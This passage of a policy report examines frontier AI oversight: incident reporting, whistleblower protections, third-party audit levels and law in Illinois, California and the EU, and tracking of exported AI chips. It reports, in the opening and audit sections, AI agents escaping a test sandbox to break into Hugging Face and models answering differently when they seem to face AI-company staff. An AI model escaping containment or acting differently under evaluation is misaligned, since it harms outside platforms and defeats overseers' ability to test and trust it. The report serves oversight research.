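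In July 2026, the law did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the public broadcaster KQED. KQED pointed out that nobody in government could say how often models had escaped at companies that did not disclose it. In November, California's governor referred to "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations he released would expand incident reporting and require transparency about the use of AI to develop AI.

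A wider definition would help most if it included serious near misses, such as stolen parameters or a model that reaches the open internet when its developer didn't intend it to. These happen more often than disasters, and officials can act on them before anyone is hurt. Judging by the triage example, the extra work would be manageable if the forms were good and most near misses proved minor.

Companies already share some of this information with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models and dangerous new capabilities, even if no one has been hurt. But the agreement is voluntary, it is unclear how the companies use it, and sharing information with a competitor doesn't inform the government.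 In November 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, the institute also found no public framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents.

### Employees, victims and false statements

Employees are the most likely to know that a company has left something out. California's law forbids a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

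Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments also removed contractors, according to the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025) criticises these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards.

California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety team who report a violation, so "illusion" is too strong. But if one of them sees a model behave alarmingly in a way that breaks no law, they can't rely on the new protection. Many early warnings will be of this kind, because the reporting law requires so little before harm occurs.

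Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. The California Legislature had already required all three, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as Illinois's improvements on California's approach. Covered employees in Illinois can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

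The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Companies that build products on another firm's model can also file a formal complaint with the AI Office if they think the provider is breaking the rules. These companies may be the first to notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation, but those that depend on the provider have reasons not to complain.

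Victims can notice what a developer has missed. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. But a victim may not know which model was responsible, or even that AI was involved.

These outside reports could also help officials estimate how many incidents developers leave out. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, while employees, victims and other outsiders report 20, ten of which the developers also reported. Developers therefore reported half of the outsiders' incidents. If they reported half of all incidents too, there were about 80 in total, and nobody reported about 30 of them. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Officials would also have to read the public's reports, which California's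 law does not require them to do.

Liability for false statements gives developers a reason to report accurately. California and New York forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers are also forbidden from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

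A prosecutor still needs a reason to investigate. A company that describes a failed safety test as a success has made a false statement, but a prosecutor can't tell that from the published document. Someone who saw the test has to come forward, or an outsider has to repeat it.

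## Third-party audits of AI developers

An auditor can repeat a developer's tests and read the records behind its public statements. California and New York let developers decide whether to hire one. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits, as Skadden notes. The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from self-reported disclosure to independent verification.

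### Auditing a company and testing a model

An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks the company behind it. An evaluator might find that a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack. An auditor would also ask whether the company tested the version it released, who could have stopped the release, and which other models its staff are using.

The most detailed plan for such audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for organisations that could carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the demand. They argue that auditors should assess the whole company, because a sound test of one model can mislead in four ways:

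- The company may control its best-known model well while staff use a riskier one internally.
- It may change the model's tools, filters or instructions after the test.
- A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still do the work when software splits the request into harmless-looking steps.
- The public service may be secure while the model's parameters are easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without its filters.

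According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators says that a model's capabilities depend on the tools, memory and budget available to it, so testing the model alone can miss a lot.

Some outside assessments don't check the developer's claims. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes assessments that mainly give a developer extra specialists, or more staff during busy periods. When a large developer discloses the role of outside evaluators, as the state laws require, readers need to know whether those evaluators checked the developer's claims or supplemented its staff.

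### An audit step by step

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test every model for dangerous hacking ability before staff use it for everyday work. An auditor wants to know whether the developer does this.

The auditor and the company first agree on which models, risks and period the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the contract record this scope and that auditors write down their tests and pass marks before seeing any results. But auditors should be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. In the example, the promise is about internal use, so an auditor who agrees to look only at released models will never test it.

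The company then gives the auditor access to models, documents and staff. It may insist that the auditor work on its premises or on a monitored laptop, much as companies do when they show secrets to a possible buyer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

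The auditor next gathers evidence, for example by comparing the company's records of computing use, which show what it trained and ran, with its file of test reports. Any model that appears only in the computing records needs an explanation. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, stresses that such records must be made at the time of the events, because a file put together for the auditor is weaker evidence.

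Auditors usually have to work from samples. If a company skipped a test on 5 of its 50 internal models, an auditor who checks 10 models at random has a 31% chance of missing all five. Checking 20 lowers that to 7%. Both figures assume that the company's list of models is complete.

The auditor should also rerun some of the tests and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. However, building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously.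 Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, which newer models no longer do.

If the auditor finds that two models were not given the test, the company can correct factual errors and add context, and the auditor records the company's objections. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors do.

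The final report gives the scope, anything left out and why, the conclusions, the reasoning and the level of confidence. The company's board sees the full version, and the public sees a redacted one. The company then fixes any problems the audit found, and the auditor checks the repairs. Such checks are routine in penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to break into their systems. The conclusions should lapse once the conditions behind them change, such as when the company replaces the model.

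### Four levels of assurance

The confidence an audit can justify depends mainly on the auditors' access and time. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost figures are rough estimates, and their dates for the upper levels depend on early investment.

| Level | Time | Auditor's access | Cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Testing of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
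| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, processes and decisions; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice visits | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

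At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. It can't rule out dangerous abilities that only skilled testers would find, or staff practices that differ from what the documents describe. In the hacking example, the auditor would learn that the company has a testing policy and that the audited model passed.

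An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and can catch carelessness, cherry-picked test results and broken promises in the areas examined. The auditor would probably find the two untested models if they were in the sample, but can miss problems outside it, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud.

AAL-3 is the first level that addresses deliberate deception. The auditor can look anywhere in the company and account for its computing power, which should expose most concealment, including any large undeclared training run. Deception is still possible through compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs, and to satisfy rival governments that don't trust each other. It could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

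The assurance level matters for compute thresholds because an auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can check the compute figure for a declared model, at least roughly, but cannot establish that the developer has declared every model. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at these levels to take many claims about computing use on trust.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. A company could count as leading, for example, if in the past year it produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

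### Outside assessment so far

Practice was well short of this when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Assessments were one-off and voluntary, and involved only a few developers. They focused on what models could do, and seldom covered how a company made decisions or whether its safeguards worked. Contracts were confidential, and developers' reports sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Evaluators had reasons not to offend developers, because they depended on them for access and sometimes for money.

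Government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and developers fixed them. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1, the only level they considered achievable at the time.

Demand for audits has grown quickly since then. OpenAI has endorsed a federal bill that would require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January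 to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### What Illinois requires

The enrolled text of the Illinois act requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Developers must also have a published framework from 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month may find little practice under the Illinois framework to examine. Companies already covered by California's law will have a framework under that law. The Illinois act's incident-reporting rules start earlier, in January 2027.

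The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which covers the framework, the reports published with new models, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. Other sections cover incident reports and whistleblower protection. The framework must describe how the company plans to handle incidents, so an auditor would see those plans, but the auditor has no explicit duty to check whether the company reported every incident.

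The law lets each company decide most of what its framework says, including what level of hacking ability is too dangerous. A developer can therefore pass its audit more easily by promising less. The audit still has some value, because a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, and until now only insiders could tell whether it had done so.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require confidentiality, restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The text doesn't mention testing models or interviewing staff, and it sets no assurance level. An audit could reach AAL-2 if the text is read generously, but a narrow reading might only let the auditor read documents in a company office, which falls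 short of AAL-1.

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the people who took part and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

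Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law is unclear about whether officials can see the redacted parts. One section gives them access on request "with redactions", but another exempts unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected them to have some.

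Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. The law does not license auditors, limit how many years a developer can keep the same one, ban them from selling the developer other services, or penalise them for poor work.

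A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost about $1 million as well. A company's reputation will probably be a stronger reason to comply than the penalty.

### The EU's approach

A company that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its systemic-risk models, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

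An EU evaluator may therefore learn a great deal about a model around the time of its release but little about the company, while an Illinois auditor may study the company's controls every year without ever testing a model. The EU code also covers more kinds of harm. According to Brundage and colleagues, it fully includes deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while California's and New York's laws include them only in part. Illinois largely shares those two states' definition of catastrophic risk.

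Illinois law requires the companies it covers to be audited, while the EU's code is voluntary. The code makes an exception for companies that can't find an evaluator, which could end up applying to most companies if evaluators stay scarce. Still, that exception is more realistic than the Illinois law, which doesn't provide for a shortage. A developer that falls under both could save effort by having one lead auditor combine the model tests with the review of its practices.

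interface, a European technology policy think tank, argues that the code can help an assurance market to grow, provided that evaluators keep commercial details safe. It wants the EU's AI Office and member states to support that market with competitions and grants, and to consider building up government testers as well.

### Are there enough auditors?

One objection to the Illinois law is that it calls for a profession that doesn't exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues write that there is no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria, and that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance more generally as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

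Audit teams also need an unusual mix of people. Chiodo argues that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Brundage and colleagues require expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Many of the people who know the field best own shares in AI companies, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and let others take part if they disclose their holdings.

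A rough calculation suggests that few auditors would be needed at first. Assume that auditors charge $250 an hour and work 1,500 hours a year. A $1 million audit then pays for 4,000 hours, and the six companies in the White House agreement would need 16 full-time auditors between them. At $5 million a year each, roughly the price of an AAL-3 audit, they would need 80. If the number of developers grew to 60, they would need 160 auditors at the lower price and 800 at the higher. Actual numbers would be lower if much of the money went to computing, and higher if Chiodo is right about the size of the teams.

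Sixteen people is not many, and large accounting and security firms could supply much of the general skill. But few specialists both understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire such specialists as subcontractors, or that several firms form a consortium. A few experts on biological risk, for example, could then work on every audit, though any blind spot they shared would affect every audit too.

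California is building a system for vetting auditors. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, and the main one, SB 813, became law that day, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organisations", which must have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state must certify such organisations by 1 January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Illinois's audit requirement begins the same day, so companies choosing their first auditor may have few certified organisations to pick from.

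The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can investigate them and remove them from the registry. The state agency in charge estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is about as much as six AAL-2 audits, although the registry also covers auditors of many other kinds of AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she expects California's framework to be the first step towards more required audits.

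Brundage and colleagues would add legal protection for auditors who follow good practice and a tiered accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialties. They also want governments to watch for shortages of auditors and respond with training programmes or help for new firms. But training takes time, and a fast expansion can fill the field with firms that can do little more than complete a checklist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public.

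Starting in 2028 with modest audits still seems better than waiting for the profession to mature, because few firms will train auditors for work that no client has to buy. The public might mistake a limited audit for a thorough one, but Illinois could reduce that risk by requiring each report to give its assurance level.

### When the audited company pays

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Financial auditors have shown that outsiders can examine very sensitive records and keep them secret, but they also missed the frauds at the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues treat those failures as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

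An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. A developer could also look for the auditor with the least demanding methods.

Some professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Auditors of frontier AI developers would find that limit hard to meet. A firm that audited all six companies in the White House agreement for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get almost 17% of its revenue from each. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and more than ten to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the limit be higher or that auditors do more work outside frontier AI.

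Evaluators depend on developers for continued access to their models, as well as for money. METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI supplied it free. A member of Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote in the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. Such a loss could threaten the survival of organisations that work mainly through these relationships.

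Closer access can make auditors less independent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors in this way was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects auditors who share desks and Friday drinks with staff to find it hard to criticise them. Yet auditors need close access to reach the higher assurance levels. Regularly replacing the individual auditors, without reducing their access, would ease this conflict.

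After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish bad practice. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter accreditation, responded to the White House agreement in *Schellman CEO* by asking who audits the auditors. An oversight board can deter careless work, but the AI developer would still choose and pay its auditor.

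To change that, somebody else has to pay or choose:

- Developers could pay into a common fund, from which a public body hires an auditor for each of them. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, describes a proposal for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.
- Insurers could require an audit before covering a developer. An insurer that pays for accidents wants an accurate answer, although some insurers currently exclude AI harms altogether.
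- Government staff could do the audits. This removes the commercial conflict, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts.

The common fund looks the most practical. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, and lawmakers could extend that charge to audits and let the state assign the auditor. Brundage and colleagues require outside payment at AAL-3 and above and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House agreement, each company hires its own auditor, so the agreement does not change who pays.

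### Annual, event-triggered and continuous audits

An annual audit, as in Illinois, works well for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but poorly for models. If a company releases a model every month and the auditor tests only the current one, eleven of the year's twelve models go untested. On average, a change will also be six months old before the next audit begins.

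Event-triggered audits follow a new release, a large training run or a serious incident. Most outside tests under the EU code are event-triggered. Continuous audits use software to monitor how a system behaves and alert the auditor when something changes.

Their costs grow differently. For D developers, the yearly totals are roughly

annual = D × A

event-triggered = D × R × E

continuous = D × (F + M × S)

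where A is the price of a yearly audit, R the number of events per developer and E the price of reviewing one. F is the fixed cost of monitoring a developer, M the number of systems monitored and S the yearly cost of each. The table applies these to one developer with invented prices: A is $1 million, E is $200,000, F is $400,000 and S is $50,000.

| Schedule | 4 releases, 8 systems | 12 releases, 24 systems |
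|---|---|---|
| Annual | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Event-triggered | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Continuous | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| All three | $2.6 million | $5.0 million |

If a developer's releases triple from 4 to 12 a year, an annual audit still costs $1 million, but it becomes shallower because the budget per release falls from $250,000 to about $83,000. The cost of event-triggered audits also triples. Monitoring costs grow more slowly because much of the software serves every system, but someone still has to investigate the alerts, and more releases will probably set off more of them.

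Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of audits on how fast the thing being audited changes. Management and security would get a deep review once or twice a year, each major release or incident would get a separate review, and automated systems would monitor the public service. An audit certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse automatically if they changed. Aviation regulators already require an organisation to seek an amended approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

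AI companies update their systems far more often than aircraft makers do, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. If the developer decides, it can avoid reviews by describing major upgrades as minor. If an auditor is already monitoring the model with automated tests, a jump in its scores could trigger a review regardless of how the developer describes the update.

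## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

To reach the higher assurance levels, an auditor has to account for all of a developer's computing power, which requires a list of the developer's chips and their locations. Government inspectors would need a similar list for a whole country. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. If the data centres that inspectors know of hold 80% of a country's AI chips, inspectors could visit all of them and still learn nothing about the other 20%.

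US export control is the closest thing to chip tracking today. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips and later checks on some of those buyers. Its controls mostly cover chips sent abroad, although most of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States. The duty to report large American clusters ended when President Biden's executive order was revoked.

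### The export rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and updated the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules have changed repeatedly since. In 2025 the bureau restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip weak enough to be allowed under earlier rules, and in January 2026 it created a way to export the much stronger H200 to China.

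Officials measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy H200s, which have about the same TPP. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on exports from the United States to China if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits. For a chip that exceeds either, they start from a presumption that they will refuse. The exporter of the H200s must apply for a licence and certify, among other things, that:

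- the exports will not delay any American customer's order;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred companies can't use the chips remotely.

The bureau expected the change to bring in only about 100 more licence applications a year, but those applications could cover a lot of computing power. If American customers had received a million H200s, the cap would allow 500,000 to go to China. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

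For the rest of the world, the newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a licence, because the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with a headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The rule also formally removed the January 2025 framework for worldwide chip licensing, which the bureau had never enforced.

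The November rule also covers renting. A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any, so exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will supply a large amount of computing to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. That is about 750 H100s, which at the rate used above would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the licence requirement begins well below the size of a frontier training cluster.

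A data centre that starts serving such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that was already serving them has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, is exempt.

After the chips arrive, an official may do an end-use check, which is a visit to confirm that the chips are at the location named in the licence and that the buyer is using them as promised. If the chips are gone, the bureau can fine the companies involved or bar them from buying American technology, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

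Export controls depend on steps taken after chips are sold. Ansari notes that the controls assume the ability to verify how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries and stop barred companies from renting equivalent computing, but that they don't provide any of these abilities themselves.

### How much the bureau can check

The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The staffing figures below come from his testimony (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), and the total budgets come from Torres (2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*).

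| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 | 65 |

The request would increase the enforcement budget almost 2.5-fold, about as much as the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows in a year. The number of chips grows about 1.6-fold a year, so even with 669 positions, the ratio of staff to chips would fall back to today's level in less than two years. The bureau also has to enforce controls on weapons parts, laboratory equipment and thousands of other goods.

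Congress has not yet approved the money. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, describes a draft with $414.2 million for the bureau. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a stopgap dated 8 December, contains no full-year Commerce budget and would extend temporary funding to 19 March 2027. The bureau would then be halfway through the fiscal year before it knew how many people it could hire.

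The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown slowly in the past. According to GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and it had no long-term plan for the workforce it needed. Its overseas staff has grown faster recently. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and about twice as many a year later.

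The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before the bureau granted a licence. Officers at embassies and consulates did about 1,620 of the checks, or 88%. The year before, they did over 1,400 in 60 countries, according to the text of a bill on congress.wiki. The number of checks they did therefore rose by at most about 16%, while the number of chips grew much faster.

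These checks cover every kind of controlled good, and the bureau doesn't report how many concerned AI chips. Roughly 20 million AI chips had been sold by the end of 2025. If they are spread around the world in the same way as computing power, 28% of them, or about 5.6 million, are outside the United States. To inspect each of these chips once a year, the bureau would have to use all 1,840 of its checks on AI chips and cover about 3,000 chips per check.

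A few hundred visits could cover much of the computing power abroad if officials chose the largest sites, because a single large data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips. That would leave thousands of smaller buyers, each of which needs its own visit however few chips it has. If 65 officers worked at the pace of the 12 in 2025, the bureau could do about 8,800 checks a year, which would help most with those small buyers.

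More staff won't help if their superiors don't act on what they find. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

### How many chips reach barred buyers

The annual report gives no estimate of how many AI chips reach buyers barred from having them. Its best public evidence is a single prosecution. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The bureau calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If convicted, the defendants face up to 20 years in prison.

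The $2.5 billion in this alleged scheme would buy about 40,000 to 70,000 chips if each chip accounts for $35,000 to $60,000 of a server's price. That range is higher than the H100's $34,000 because newer chips cost more and a server contains other expensive parts. China's tenth of the world's AI compute is equivalent to around 1.7 million H100s, so that many H100-class chips would equal roughly 2% to 4% of China's total.

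The true total could be lower than this estimate, because a conspiracy charge doesn't establish that every server arrived and a court has yet to test the evidence. It could also be higher, because the estimate covers only one network and investigators are more likely to find large schemes than small ones.

Random checks would give a better estimate of how many buyers pass on their chips. If officials visited 200 foreign buyers chosen at random and found that six no longer had their chips, the best estimate would be that 3% of foreign buyers had passed them on, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. The bureau has good reason to visit suspicious buyers first, because that catches more offenders, but the failure rate among those buyers can't be applied to the rest. Setting aside even a tenth of its checks for random visits would let the bureau give Congress an estimate for all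 buyers.

The bureau counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. Few of these cases seem to involve AI chips. The report includes convictions for sending firearms to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela, and the largest recent corporate settlements concerned chipmaking equipment ($252 million, from Applied Materials) and chip design software ($95 million, from Cadence). Penalties in 2025 totaled about 13% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. For a smuggler who expects a large profit, the chance of being caught and the prison sentence probably matter more than fines of that size.

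### Registries, customer checks and signal delays

Each end-use check takes an officer's time, so checking more chips this way requires more officers. Three proposals would reduce the work per chip.

The simplest way to track AI chips is a registry, a database that records each chip's serial number, owner and location. The manufacturer makes the first entry, and each owner reports when it sells, moves or scraps the chip. Since so few companies make advanced chips, the first entries would be easy to collect. Barnett and colleagues want such tracking to cover both past and new shipments, and they see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors.

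A registry also makes each inspection more efficient. An inspector who counts 9,800 chips at a site needs a registry to know whether that is the right number. The inspector can also pick serial numbers from the registry at random and ask to see those chips. If 2% of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That sample size is enough whether the site should have 10,000 chips or 100,000, so the work per chip falls as data centres get bigger. The inspector has to read the serial numbers from the chips themselves, because a list supplied by the operator wouldn't be independent evidence that the chips are there.

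A registry shows who owns a chip but not who rents it. To find out who rents it, cloud companies have to check their customers, much as banks do, by asking who the customer is, who owns the company and what it plans to use the computing for. The November rule already requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check for direct and indirect ownership by companies from China and other embargoed countries.

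Ansari considers customer checks technically straightforward for any one cloud company, and describes a proposal under which companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold. They would not need to see the customer's data or code. But no company can see what its customers rent elsewhere. A regulator could combine the totals only if all the companies identified each customer in the same way and reported to the same place.

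Companies, rather than officials, have to do this work, and many will need guidance. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. But the bureau answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before, which suggests that demand for guidance is growing.

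Location verification, the third proposal, would let a chip show roughly where it is without a visit. It works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result at once.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the round trip took.

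No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = c × t / 2

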